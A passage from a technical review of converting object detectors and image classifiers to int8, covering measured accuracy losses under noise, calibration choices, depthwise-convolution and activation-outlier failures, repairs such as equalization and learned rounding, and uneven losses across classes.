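Karimov and colleagues also degraded the validation images. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 30 brightness levels out of 255 for "low" noise and 35 to 55 for "medium" noise. In other tests they blurred the images, reduced the contrast or compressed the files heavily. They then made a second int8 version of each model, calibrated on an equal mix of clean and degraded images, to see whether it would perform better.

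The next table gives the relative loss under noise, meaning the percentage of its own clean-image score that each version lost.

| YOLO12 size | Low noise: float32 | Low noise: int8, clean calibration | Low noise: int8, mixed calibration | Medium noise: float32 | Medium noise: int8, clean calibration | Medium noise: int8, mixed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 24.5 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
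| Small | 18.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Large | 12.0 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Extra-large | 11.1 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 28.1 |

Noise lowered accuracy in every format. With ordinary calibration, int8 started with a lower score than float32 and always lost a larger share of it. Under medium noise, the extra-large model fell from 55.1 to about 40.1 in float32 and from 52.0 to about 34.0 in int8, so the gap between them roughly doubled, from 3.1 to about 6 points. For the nano model, the gap shrank from 7.2 to about 3.4 points, but only because the float32 score had dropped to about 16.5.

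Blur was less harmful, with medium blur lowering most versions' scores by 11% to 13%. At two of the five sizes, int8 lost a slightly smaller share of its score than float32. Low contrast and heavy compression mostly lowered scores by less than 2%.

Calibrating on degraded images made no difference to the nano and small models. Under low noise, it made the medium model worse and the large model better, by about five percentage points each. These changes are hard to explain because the two int8 versions of each model score nearly the same on clean images and under medium noise. The two calibrations probably produced almost the same ranges, and some of the low-noise figures may be wrong.

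For the extra-large model, mixed calibration appears to help in every column, but it also lowered the score on clean images from 52.0 to 50.3. After accounting for that drop, the two int8 versions score the same under low noise (45.5) and medium blur (44.2), and mixed calibration is ahead only under medium noise (36.2 against 34.0). The choice of calibration images may still matter, because artificial noise on ordinary photographs is a poor substitute for images taken at night or in rain.

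### Five small detectors and quantization-aware training

*Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures* (Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares post-training quantization with quantization-aware training on five small detectors. The tests used a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker board than the one in the fruit study. The scores are mAP@0.5 on COCO, which is higher than mAP for the same detector.

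| Detector | float32 | int8, post-training | int8, quantization-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV2 | 40.1 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| SSD-Lite-MobileNetV3 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv5s | 46.2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 42.8 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| NanoDet-m | 38.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 |

Post-training quantization lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points. Quantization-aware training reduced the drop to between 0.3 and 0.9 points, recovering roughly 70% to 80% of the lost accuracy. The training took 10,000 steps of 16 images each, less than one and a half passes through COCO's 118,000 training images. Some of the recovery may come from the extra training itself, which the float32 versions did not get.

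Jabbar and colleagues also cite YOLO-NAS, a detector whose designers searched for a network structure that tolerates int8. It lost only 0.45 to 0.65 points without retraining.

The int8 figures from Jabbar and colleagues need some caution because the Jetson Nano may not support int8. NVIDIA's support table for TensorRT 8.2 lists float16 but not int8 for chips of the Nano's generation. The Nano does not support int8, according to a reply to Mehrul in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How to generate and verify an INT8 calibration cache (.cache) for trtexec*. Jabbar and colleagues, who used TensorRT 8.4, nevertheless measured int8 as about three times as fast as float32, with YOLOv5s taking 45 milliseconds instead of 142. If the board was really running another format, the accuracy scores may not be int8 scores either.

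Their description of the calibration is also inconsistent. They took 1,024 calibration images from the validation set and tested on all of it, but also state that the calibration and test images did not overlap. Any overlap could make int8 look slightly more accurate than it is. The benefit of quantization-aware training is plausible and agrees with earlier work, but its exact size is uncertain. They did not test float16, which the Nano supports.

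### The same detector on four kinds of fruit

Dimitrovski and colleagues measured float32 accuracy twice, once in PyTorch, which they had used to train the detectors, and once in TensorRT, so readers can separate the effect of int8 from the effect of changing software. The scores are mAP, and the last two columns give the loss from PyTorch float32 to int8.

| Fruit | PyTorch float32 | TensorRT float32 | TensorRT float16 | TensorRT int8 | Loss, points | Loss, relative |
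|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangoes | 72.3 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 2.1 | 2.9% |
| Blueberries | 67.3 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 63.6 | 3.7 | 5.4% |
| Strawberries | 86.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 82.5 | 3.9 | 4.5% |
| Apples | 49.5 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 2.4 | 4.8% |

Moving to TensorRT lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, even in float32. Going from float32 to int8 within TensorRT lowered it by another 1.9 to 3.4 points. Dimitrovski and colleagues calibrated on all the training images for each fruit, using the minimum-maximum method. That method is sensitive to outliers, so percentile or entropy calibration might have preserved more accuracy.

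Int8 was no faster than float16. The network took about 6.2 milliseconds per image in float16 and 6.1 to 6.3 in int8, though int8 used 12% to 14% less energy. Dimitrovski and colleagues chose float16 for their fruit-counting system.

These losses seem to conflict with other accounts of YOLO26. Sapkota and Karkee state that its int8 versions keep nearly the same mAP as float32, and *YOLO26* (2025) describes the model's accuracy as consistent in float16 and int8. The losses were measured on four fruit detectors of one size, so they may not hold for every YOLO26 model, but anyone planning to use one in int8 should measure the loss first.

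### Losses in points and in percent

A drop in score from 50 to 45 is an absolute loss of 5 points and a relative loss of 10%. The same results can rank differently on the two measures. In the fruit study, the strawberry detector lost the most points, but the blueberry detector lost the largest share of its original score.

Papers often write "%" for both percentage points and relative losses. In their abstract, Karimov and colleagues put the int8 loss at about 3–7% of mAP, meaning percentage points. The relative loss is 5% to 18%. A reader who took the 7% as relative would expect the nano model's mAP to fall from 40.5 to 37.6, but it fell to 33.3.

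Neither the absolute nor the relative drop in accuracy shows directly how many more mistakes a system makes. Suppose a pedestrian detector's recall falls from 94% to 92%, a loss of 2 points, or about 2% in relative terms. The detector now misses 8 pedestrians in 100 instead of 6, an increase of a third, and no longer meets the SMIRK requirement to miss at most 7%. For a safety requirement, engineers should count misses and false detections directly.

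### Why "less than 1%" can be wrong

Quantizing a network to int8 can lower accuracy by less than 1% for a classifier but by much more for a modern detector. Engineers often read that the loss is below 1%, and *CucumberVision at the Edge* reports that the procedure Wu and colleagues recommended in 2020 kept accuracy within 1% of the floating-point score for a wide range of networks.

Gherasim and García Sánchez tested image classifiers and object detectors on the same tablet with the same conversion software. With int8, the classifiers ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 lost half a point or less, and the smaller ResNet-18 lost 2.9 points. Every YOLOv8 detector lost more than 6 points. The researchers attribute the difference to the task, since a detector has to locate an object as well as identify it.

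Such a difference is to be expected, because a classifier picks the category with the highest score. If "dog" scores 9.0 and "cat" 6.0, an error of 0.3 in each does not change the result. A detector's box coordinates have no such margin. If rounding moves the box around a pedestrian 40 pixels wide by two pixels sideways, its IoU with the correct box falls from 1 to 0.90, and it fails the strictest of the ten IoU thresholds in mAP. mAP also depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence across the whole test set, so small changes in confidence can lower it even when every object still has a box.

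The task cannot be the whole explanation, because some detectors lose very little. *SysNoise* (2023) gives int8 losses of 0.03 to 0.10 points for five versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, two older detectors. In *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), a detector small enough for a microcontroller lost 0.3 points of mAP@0.5. ResNet and YOLOv8 differ in both structure and task, and the comparison on the tablet cannot separate the effects of the two.

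Classifiers can also lose a lot of accuracy. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), int8 quantization reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 73.0% to 66.5%, while two of the other three classifiers lost only 1 to 2 points. On the tablet, a ResNet-50 with different weights and a different test set lost 0.4 points.

The loss can vary widely within one system. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a system in which one network finds people, another estimates their pose and a third recognises falls. Int8 quantization lowered the first network's score by 0.45 points, the second's by about 9 and the third's by about 21. Testing only the first network would have missed the much larger losses in the other two.

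### Decoding, resizing and post-processing

The software around a network also changes when the network moves from the training computer to a device. *SysNoise* was an early attempt to measure the effect of this change. The researchers trained networks with one set of software choices and tested them with others, changing the weights only in the tests of lower precision.

Some of these choices affect the image before it reaches the network. Programs that decode JPEG files use slightly different approximations, so the same file can produce slightly different pixels. When resizing an image, one program may copy the nearest pixel while another takes a weighted average of four. Other differences arise inside the network or after it. For example, some programs add 1 when calculating the width and height of a box, and others do not. For an object 20 pixels wide and 50 high, one extra pixel in both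 width and height lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.93.

| What changed after training | Loss of mAP across the detectors, points |
|---|---|
| JPEG decoder, worst case | 0.01–0.04 |
| Resizing method, worst case | 1.1–3.2 |
| Colour conversion | 0.1–0.4 |
| Method of enlarging arrays inside the network | 0.4–1.7 |
| Rounding a layer's output size up instead of down | 2.5–3.1 |
| Int8 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Box calculation in post-processing | 2.2–3.4 |
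| All of these that apply, combined | 3.5–10.7 |

For these detectors, int8 was among the least important changes. Changing the JPEG decoder hardly affected them either, though it lowered some classifiers' accuracy by about 2 points. The effects can also reinforce each other. Int8 lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 points when the researchers added it to other changes.

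The simplest remedy is to use the same decoding, resizing and box calculation in training and on the device. Where this isn't possible, training on a mixture of methods helps. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method had an accuracy of 76.6% with that method and 72.1% with the worst of the six methods compared. Picking resizing methods at random during training kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six.

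Newer software has not removed the problem. Gherasim and García Sánchez found that converting ResNet classifiers from PyTorch to LiteRT lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points even in float32. For four of the five classifiers, this loss was larger than the further loss from int8. Engineers who compared PyTorch float32 directly with int8 on the device would attribute both losses to int8. To separate the two losses, engineers also need to test the converted network in float32, with the image processing that the device will use. If the device's accelerator handles only integers, they can run this test on a CPU.

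## Why do some networks fail when converted to int8?

Int8 conversion usually fails when numbers of very different sizes have to share one scale. The scale must be large enough to cover the largest numbers, so the smallest round to zero. This can happen to a layer's weights, its activations or the network's final output. Some activation functions and network blocks also convert badly because a small rounding error in them has a large effect.

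Most of these failures can be fixed, but a fix may slow the network down, require training data or work only on certain networks. Engineers therefore need to know which part of the network is causing the failure before they choose a fix.

### Depthwise convolutions and unequal channels

An ordinary convolution calculates each output channel from all the input channels. With 64 input channels and 3 × 3 blocks, each output channel has 576 weights. A depthwise convolution calculates each output channel from a single input channel, with only nine weights, and a simpler layer then mixes the channels. This requires much less arithmetic, so many networks for phones and small boards use it. MobileNet, a family of image classifiers from Google, is the best-known example.

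Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, simulated int8 on several classifiers. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Network | Floating point | int8, one weight scale per layer | int8, per-channel weight scales | int8, one scale per layer, quantization-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | 70.9 | 0.1 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
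| ResNet-v1-50 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

The test images come from 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing. With only the activations in int8, MobileNet-v1 still scored 70.8%, so the loss came from converting the weights. Krishnamoorthi attributes it to batch normalization, because folding it into the convolution multiplies each channel's weights by a different factor.

Per-channel scales solved most of the problem with asymmetric weights, which the table shows. With symmetric weights, which LiteRT and TensorRT use, MobileNet-v2 reached 69.8% accuracy, but MobileNet-v1 reached only 59.1%.

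Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, plotted the weights of the first depthwise layer in MobileNetV2 and found that they differ strongly between channels. If all of a channel's weights are smaller in magnitude than half the quantization step shared by the layer's channels, they all round to zero, and the channel's output is the same for every image.

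Detectors built on MobileNet have the same weakness. With one scale per layer, the mAP of an SSDLite detector based on MobileNetV2 fell from 68.5 to 10.6 on the Pascal VOC test images.

Rounding the weights of a depthwise layer can also shift a channel's average output up or down. In a sum of 576 products, many of the rounding errors cancel out, but a depthwise channel sums only nine, which is too few for the errors to cancel reliably. Suppose the rounding errors of a channel's nine weights add up to 0.02 and its average incoming activation is 3. The channel's output is then too high by 0.06 on average, and the next layer receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on.

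### Equalization and bias correction

Nagel and colleagues developed two repairs in 2019 that need neither retraining nor images. The first, cross-layer equalization, makes the channels more similar before conversion. It relies on a property of ReLU: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The converter can therefore divide a channel's weights and bias by a factor *s* and multiply the next layer's weights for that channel by *s*, and the float32 network gives the same result as before. The best factor is

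*s* = √(*r*₁ / *r*₂)

where *r*₁ is the range of the channel's weights in the first layer and *r*₂ the range of the weights that multiply it in the second.

Suppose the largest first-layer weight is 8 for channel A and 0.2 for channel B, and the largest second-layer weights for these channels are 0.5 and 5. Equalization divides each channel's first-layer weights by a factor, here 4 for A and 0.2 for B, and multiplies its second-layer weights by the same factor. The largest weights are then 2 for A and 1 for B in both layers, which reduces the difference between the channels in the first layer from 40-fold to twofold.

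Dividing by a factor below 1 makes the channel's bias larger, which can widen the activation range. Nagel and colleagues therefore move part of a large bias into the next layer, which they call absorbing the bias. The step is an approximation and slightly changes the float32 network.

The second repair, bias correction, estimates how far rounding has shifted each channel's average output and subtracts that amount from the bias. In the example above, it would subtract 0.06. The estimate depends on the average input, which the converter can calculate from the stored batch normalization values or measure on unlabelled images.

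| MobileNetV2 in int8 | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One weight scale per layer, no repair | 0.12 |
| Bias correction alone | 52.02 |
| Equalization | 69.91 |
| Equalization and absorbed biases | 70.92 |
| Equalization, absorbed biases and bias correction | 71.19 |
| Per-channel scales instead | 70.65 |

The original network scored 71.72% in float32. All three steps together brought the SSDLite detector's score back up from 10.6 to 67.9, slightly above the 67.5 it reached with per-channel scales. The steps add no work when the network runs, so they are useful on chips that do not support per-channel scales.

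Equalization has limits, however. MobileNetV2 uses ReLU6, a ReLU whose output is capped at 6. Scaling would give each channel a different cap, so Nagel and colleagues first replaced ReLU6 with ordinary ReLU, which lowered accuracy by 0.02 points. They also equalized only the layers inside each residual block, because the rescaling does not work across the connections that skip over a block.

SiLU, the activation function in many YOLO detectors, does not scale with its input the way ReLU does. Doubling the input from 2 to 4 raises SiLU's output from 1.76 to 3.93, which is more than double. Equalizing across a SiLU would therefore change the float32 network's output.

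### Activation outliers

A few very large activations can also make the step too coarse, and per-channel weight scales do not help against them.

This problem is most common in transformers, the type of network behind large language models and a growing number of vision systems. In *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, Kaliaperumal (2026) converted BERT-base, a language model trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Its accuracy was 89.66% in float32. It fell sharply when all weights and activations were 8-bit, and returned to 89.42% when Kaliaperumal kept some parts of the network in higher precision. A few channels dominated the activations, and they became more dominant in deeper layers because residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry large values forward.

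*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traces the outliers to attention layers that learn to add almost nothing to some tokens. An attention layer divides its attention among the tokens with softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive and add up to 1. When the layer has nothing useful to add to a token, it cannot set all the attention to zero, so it learns to put nearly all of it on a token that carries little information. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) had earlier linked the outliers in BERT to attention on the marker that separates sentences.

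Softmax gives a token a near-zero share only when its score is far below another token's. For one token to get a ten-thousandth of another's share, its score has to be 9.2 lower, and for a millionth, 13.8 lower. An exact zero would require an infinite difference, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. The network also normalizes its activations between layers, which shrinks them, so earlier layers have to produce very large values to create these differences.

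*Quantizable Transformers* proposes either a softmax that can reach exactly zero or a gate that can switch off a layer's output. Networks trained with either change were much easier to convert, and their floating-point accuracy was no lower. But both methods change the network's structure before training, so they don't help an engineer who already has a trained network.

For a trained network, the usual fix is to keep the affected activations at more than 8 bits. In their 2021 white paper, Nagel and colleagues kept a few of BERT-base's activations at 16 bits, and its average score on a set of language tests fell only from 83.1 to 82.8. In the 2021 study of BERT, groups of channels also had their own activation scales, which keeps everything in 8 bits but requires extra rescaling while the network runs.

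Vision transformers have outliers too. According to *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), they appear in different patches from one image to the next, so an engineer cannot exempt a fixed part of the image from quantization. One remedy is to add register tokens, which contain no part of the image and absorb the large values instead. *Colinearity Decay* (2026) limits the outliers during training but warns against limiting them too much, because very small activations may also be harmful.

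In convolutional networks, an activation function with an upper limit, such as ReLU6, is a simple way to prevent outliers, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026) reports a preference for ReLU6 after classifiers using ordinary ReLU each reached only 66% to 69% accuracy. Krishnamoorthi, however, found that MobileNet-v1 scored slightly higher with ReLU, both in floating point and after quantization-aware training. The two tests used different networks and hardware, so both functions are worth trying if there is time to retrain.

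### SiLU, squeeze-and-excitation and a failed raptor classifier

SiLU multiplies each input by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. Its output never falls below about −0.28, while large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged. If the outputs range from −0.28 to 10, an asymmetric int8 scale has a step of 0.04 and leaves only seven integers for the negative outputs. A symmetric scale leaves three or four. The network can no longer tell apart many of the inputs that SiLU turns into small negative numbers.

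Hardware can make this worse. Nagel and colleagues note in their white paper that a chip without built-in support for SiLU needs an extra quantization step before and after it. The accuracy that SiLU adds in floating point may then disappear.

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, a simple kind of attention, are also sensitive. Each block averages every channel over the whole image, uses the averages to calculate a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channel by that factor. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, rounding can change a factor of 0.02 by up to 10%. Every activation in that channel is then wrong by the same percentage and in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out in the next layer.

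EfficientNet-B0 is a small image classifier that uses depthwise convolutions, SiLU activations and squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Nishikawa trained it to distinguish six species of birds of prey, so that a wind turbine can stop when a protected eagle approaches, and tested it with 1,882 images on a Jetson Orin Nano (*Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices*, 2026).

| Version | Accuracy, % | Time per image, ms |
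|---|---|---|
| float16 | 92.67 | 3.14 |
| int8, post-training quantization | 84.75 | 2.37 |
| int8, quantization-aware training | 88.95 | 5.97 |
| int8, modified network, post-training quantization | 15.30 | 1.15 |

The float16 model predicted the same species as the float32 model for all but one image. Ordinary int8 conversion lowered average recall from 93.5% to 85.7%, so the classifier failed to recognise about 14 birds in 100 instead of 6 or 7.

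Nishikawa modified the network to make it easier to quantize, removing the squeeze-and-excitation blocks and replacing SiLU with ReLU6. These changes lowered its float32 accuracy to about 88%, and int8 conversion then reduced it to 15.3%, slightly below the 17% expected from guessing among six species. SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation cannot have caused this failure, because they had already been removed. The depthwise convolutions or the calibration may be the cause, but Nishikawa does not trace the failure to a particular layer.

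Another result suggests that the conversion method mattered as much as the network. Nishikawa added explicit "quantize" and "dequantize" steps to the original EfficientNet-B0 and calibrated it. Before quantization-aware training, this network scored 15.9%, while the ordinary conversion of the same network scored 84.75%. With the ordinary method, the version of TensorRT used could leave some layers in higher precision, which may explain part of the difference.

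Quantization-aware training recovered much of the accuracy but made the int8 network slower than the float16 version. TensorRT could not merge all the steps added by this training with the neighbouring layers, so the chip spent extra time converting between formats. Upgrading to TensorRT 10.7 did not solve this. On a data-centre GPU, the retrained int8 network still took 1.66 times as long as the float16 version. Nishikawa kept float16, which was already about nine times as fast as the turbine system required.

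### Pixel coordinates and confidences in one tensor

A detector can also fail at the last step, when it outputs its results. *CucumberVision at the Edge* describes a system that measures cucumbers in a greenhouse. A small YOLO26 network finds and outlines each cucumber, and other software calculates its length. The researchers converted the entire network to int8 with ONNX Runtime and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Detection became 2.43 times as fast, but the network returned no detections for any image.

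Minimum-maximum, entropy and percentile calibration with one scale per tensor all failed, as did minimum-maximum calibration with per-channel scales. Tests on a second platform and with another version of ONNX Runtime also failed.

The detector uses the head that works without non-maximum suppression. It returns 300 candidates in a single tensor, with 38 numbers for each. Some of these are box coordinates, which run from 0 to 640 pixels, and one is the confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. One scale has to serve them all:

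1. To cover 640 pixels with 255 steps, each step has to be at least 640 / 255 = 2.51.
2. A number rounds to zero if it is less than half a step. A confidence of 0.85 therefore becomes zero once the step exceeds 1.70.
3. With a step of 2.51, half a step is 1.25, so even a confidence of 1 becomes zero.

No candidate can then pass the confidence threshold. The paper gives 1.63 instead of 1.70 as the limit for a confidence of 0.85, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The actual step in the converted network was 7.71, which corresponds to a range of about 1,966, three times as wide as the image. The paper does not explain why the range was so wide.

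Float16 avoids the problem because it can store 0.85 accurately next to 640. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the float16 version's boxes were within 1 pixel of the float32 version's and its confidences within 0.001.

The researchers conclude that no calibration strategy can prevent the failure. This is true of a tensor with a single 8-bit scale that must hold pixel coordinates up to 640. Clipping coordinates at about 433 pixels during calibration could reduce the quantization step to just under 1.70, but it would ruin boxes in the right and lower thirds of the image. Every confidence above 0.85 would also round to the same number.

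Changing the output solves the problem. If the network divides its coordinates by 640 before joining them to the confidences, both run from 0 to 1 and can share a step of 0.004, provided the values in the other columns are small too. The coordinates are then wrong by at most 1.25 pixels. Separate tensors for boxes and confidences, each with its own scale, give the same accuracy. A 16-bit integer output would have a step of about 0.01, which is fine enough for both. All these changes require access to the exported network, and for the last one the chip must also support 16-bit output.

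The cause is the shared tensor, which older detectors can also have, although the paper presents the failure as a weakness of heads that need no non-maximum suppression. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), an int8 version of YOLOv8n, which does need non-maximum suppression, also returned no detections. All 8,400 candidates had non-zero box coordinates but class scores of exactly zero. The researchers did not find the cause, but YOLOv8 normally exports its coordinates and scores in one tensor, so the same rounding would explain it. Their int8 model was about a quarter of the original's file size but ran more slowly.

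For the cucumber detector, the researchers chose to leave the detection head in float32 and convert only the rest.

| Version on the Raspberry Pi 4 | Detection time, ms | Model file, MB | Memory, MB | Mean error in length, cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1,929 | 41.7 | 682 | 0.82 |
| int8, head in float32 | 1,406 | 15.1 | 594 | 1.12 |
| int8 throughout | 793 | 11.1 | 460 | no detections |

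The head contains 12.6% of the convolution weights, and the researchers write that most of the benefit of int8 conversion remains when the head stays in float32. That is true of the file size, which keeps 87% of its reduction, but not of the speed. The repaired version is 1.37 times as fast as float32 and saves 523 milliseconds per image, less than half of the 1,136 milliseconds that full conversion saved.

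Getting the detections back did not restore the original measurement accuracy. The average error rose by 0.30 centimetres, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.83. This is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), but the 50 images show only seven cucumbers, so the test could easily miss a real loss. The range expected to contain 95% of individual errors also widened, from between −1.5 and +2.6 centimetres to between −3.4 and +3.7.

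A detection head may need extra precision even if its outputs are separate. In *A Hardware-Aware Analysis of PTQ and QAT Quantized CNNs for Object Detection*, Jariri, Allabouche and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny detector to find one handwritten digit in a 64 × 64 pixel image. They converted it with hls4ml, a tool that turns networks into circuits for FPGAs (chips with configurable wiring). After quantization-aware training, the int8 network had an average IoU of 0.89 in software, but only 0.275 in a simulation of the circuit with hls4ml's default number formats. Adding fractional bits to the part that calculates the boxes raised the simulated IoU to 0.889. Digit classification accuracy stayed at about 73%, compared with 93% in software, so the box head was not the only problem.

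Jariri and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that post-training quantization is unsuitable for detectors. They report an int8 accuracy of 41.2% in their results but about 10% in the abstract. The accuracy of a 16-bit version fell from 93.55% to 68.4%, even though 16-bit steps can be 256 times finer than 8-bit ones. Rounding alone is unlikely to cause so large a drop, so badly chosen ranges are a more probable cause. Many larger detectors have lost only a few points in int8 without retraining.

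### Finding the layer that causes the loss

A drop in accuracy does not reveal which of these causes is at work. The white paper by Nagel and colleagues recommends the following order of tests, which engineers can run in software that simulates int8:

1. Switch off the rounding in the converted network and check that it matches the original. If it doesn't, the fault is in the conversion software or the image processing.
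2. Quantize only the weights, then only the activations.
3. If the weights cause the loss, try equalization, per-channel scales, and bias correction or learned rounding. If the activations cause it, try other calibration methods.
4. If the loss remains, quantize one array of numbers at a time and leave everything else in float32.
5. Plot the numbers in the arrays that cause the largest losses, channel by channel. The plot may show an outlier or a channel with tiny weights.
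6. Give those arrays a different range or more bits, then convert the whole network and test it again.

In Krishnamoorthi's tests of MobileNet-v1, step 2 was enough to identify the weights as the cause. Step 4 would reveal the cucumber detector's fault, because quantizing only the final tensor removes every detection. Keeping that tensor and the last few calculations in float32 might then be enough to fix it. The convolutions in the head could still run in int8, which would probably be faster than running the whole head in float32.

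Step 4 takes almost three hours for a detector with 100 arrays, tested on 5,000 images at 20 milliseconds per image. A few hundred images are enough for a first search.

Testing arrays one at a time can also miss a loss that builds up over many layers, each of which looks harmless alone. It helps to run the test in reverse, by converting the whole network to int8 and then returning one layer or block at a time to float32 to see which change recovers the most accuracy.

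A network converted to int8 can fail in a way that a standard accuracy score doesn't detect. In *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026), researchers converted a warehouse tracking system to int8 section by section. Converting the layers that extract and combine image features increased its speed from 28.2 to 36.1 frames per second. HOTA, a standard score that combines detection and tracking, rose slightly from 47.0% to 47.8%, but the average time the system followed a person without losing track fell from 60 seconds to 12.3 seconds.

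In *Selective Focus*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2024) added the same amount of noise to each output of a lane detector in turn and measured how far the points on the detected lanes moved, with a fixed penalty for missing or extra points. Noise in some outputs distorted the lanes far more than noise in others. Within an output, noise in the parts that describe a lane also did much more harm than noise in the background. Averaging the error over the whole output would hide this second difference, because the background is much larger. A similar test for a pedestrian detector could count missed pedestrians after adding noise to the coordinates or the confidences.

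### What the repairs cost

| Repair | Helps with | Requires | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-channel weight scales | unequal channels | support from the chip | small |
| Cross-layer equalization | unequal channels | ReLU or a similar function | none |
| Bias correction | shifted averages | batch normalization values or unlabelled images | none |
| Learned rounding | rounding of weights, mainly below 8 bits | about 1,000 unlabelled images | none |
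| Sensitive layers in floating point | outliers, mixed outputs | a chip that supports both formats | slower than full int8 |
| Quantization-aware training | most causes | training data and computing time | none in principle |

Learned rounding decides for each weight whether to round up or down, instead of always choosing the nearest value. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) show in *Up or Down?* why the nearest value is not always best. In their example, two weights have rounding errors *a* and *b*, measured in steps, which together increase the network's error in proportion to *a*² + *b*² + *ab*. If both weights lie 0.4 of a step above an integer, rounding both down gives 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48. Rounding one down and the other up gives 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.28, which is lower because the two errors partly cancel out.

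AdaRound searches layer by layer for better combinations of rounding weights up or down, which took ten minutes on one graphics card for ResNet18. With 4-bit weights, it raised the network's accuracy from 24.0% to 68.6%, compared with 38.9% for bias correction and 69.7% for the original network. The gain in int8 is likely to be much smaller, because ResNet18 loses only about 0.1 points there even without AdaRound. Learned rounding also cannot help a channel whose weights are all much smaller than one quantization step.

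These methods do not always recover all the lost accuracy. In their white paper, Nagel and colleagues report an int8 loss of no more than 0.7% for all the networks they converted with their recommended procedure. But EfficientDet-D1, the only object detector among them, fell from an mAP of 40.1 to 38.7 with per-channel scales and to 38.3 with one scale per layer.

Leaving layers in floating point is often the quickest repair because it needs no training. However, each change of format takes time, and a chip that works only in integers, such as the Edge TPU, cannot run those layers, so they would have to run on the CPU. If that takes too long, the engineer can change the output, as for the cucumber detector, or retrain the network with the rounding included. After retraining, the engineer needs to measure speed on the actual device as well as accuracy, since the added steps can make an int8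 network slower than float16.

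## Which objects, classes and conditions lose the most?

Conversion to lower precision mostly affects objects that the float32 network only just recognised. These may belong to a rare class, be far from the camera or appear at night, but no single group loses the most in every network. The clearest evidence of large, uneven losses comes from networks with fewer than 8 bits. Few int8 results are broken down by distance or lighting, so engineers have to measure the loss for the groups that matter to their system.

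### How an average hides a concentrated loss

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 road users, of whom 200 (2%) are in wheelchairs. The float32 detector finds 9,000 of the 10,000, including 180 wheelchair users. The int8 detector finds the same number of other road users but only 130 wheelchair users. Overall recall falls from 90.0% to 89.5%, while recall for wheelchair users falls from 90% to 65%. A loss of 25 points in 2% of the objects lowers the average by only 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 points. If recall for everyone else rose by about half a point, the average would not change.

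mAP gives every category the same weight, however rare it is, but this offers only limited protection. With 80 categories, a drop of 25 points in one of them lowers mAP by 0.3 points. mAP also hides losses within a category. COCO has a single category for people, so children, wheelchair users and pedestrians in the dark all count towards the same score.

### Why borderline cases change first

Rounding changes a classifier's answer only if it reverses the order of the two highest scores, which is more likely when the gap between them is small. Suppose the changes that rounding makes to this gap follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The answer then changes in about 31% of cases when the gap is 0.1, but in fewer than one in a million when the gap is 1.

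A detector's confidence threshold works the same way. A group with many objects close to the threshold can lose the most, even if the rounding errors are the same size for every group.

Rounding can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a tester runs both versions of a classifier on the same 10,000 images:

| | int8 right | int8 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| float32 right | 7,300 | 300 |
| float32 wrong | 280 | 2,120 |

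Accuracy falls only from 76.0% to 75.8%, but 300 answers have changed from right to wrong and 280 from wrong to right. More may have changed from one wrong category to another. Engineers who approved the float32 network after studying its mistakes will not have seen the int8 network's 300 new ones. In a braking system, finding one more pedestrian does not make up for missing another. Engineers can find such changes by comparing the two networks answer by answer, or object by object for a detector.

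### Uneven losses across ImageNet classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such changes in ResNet-50 classifiers using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested float16, int8 and pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, and trained 30 networks for each method.

They tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

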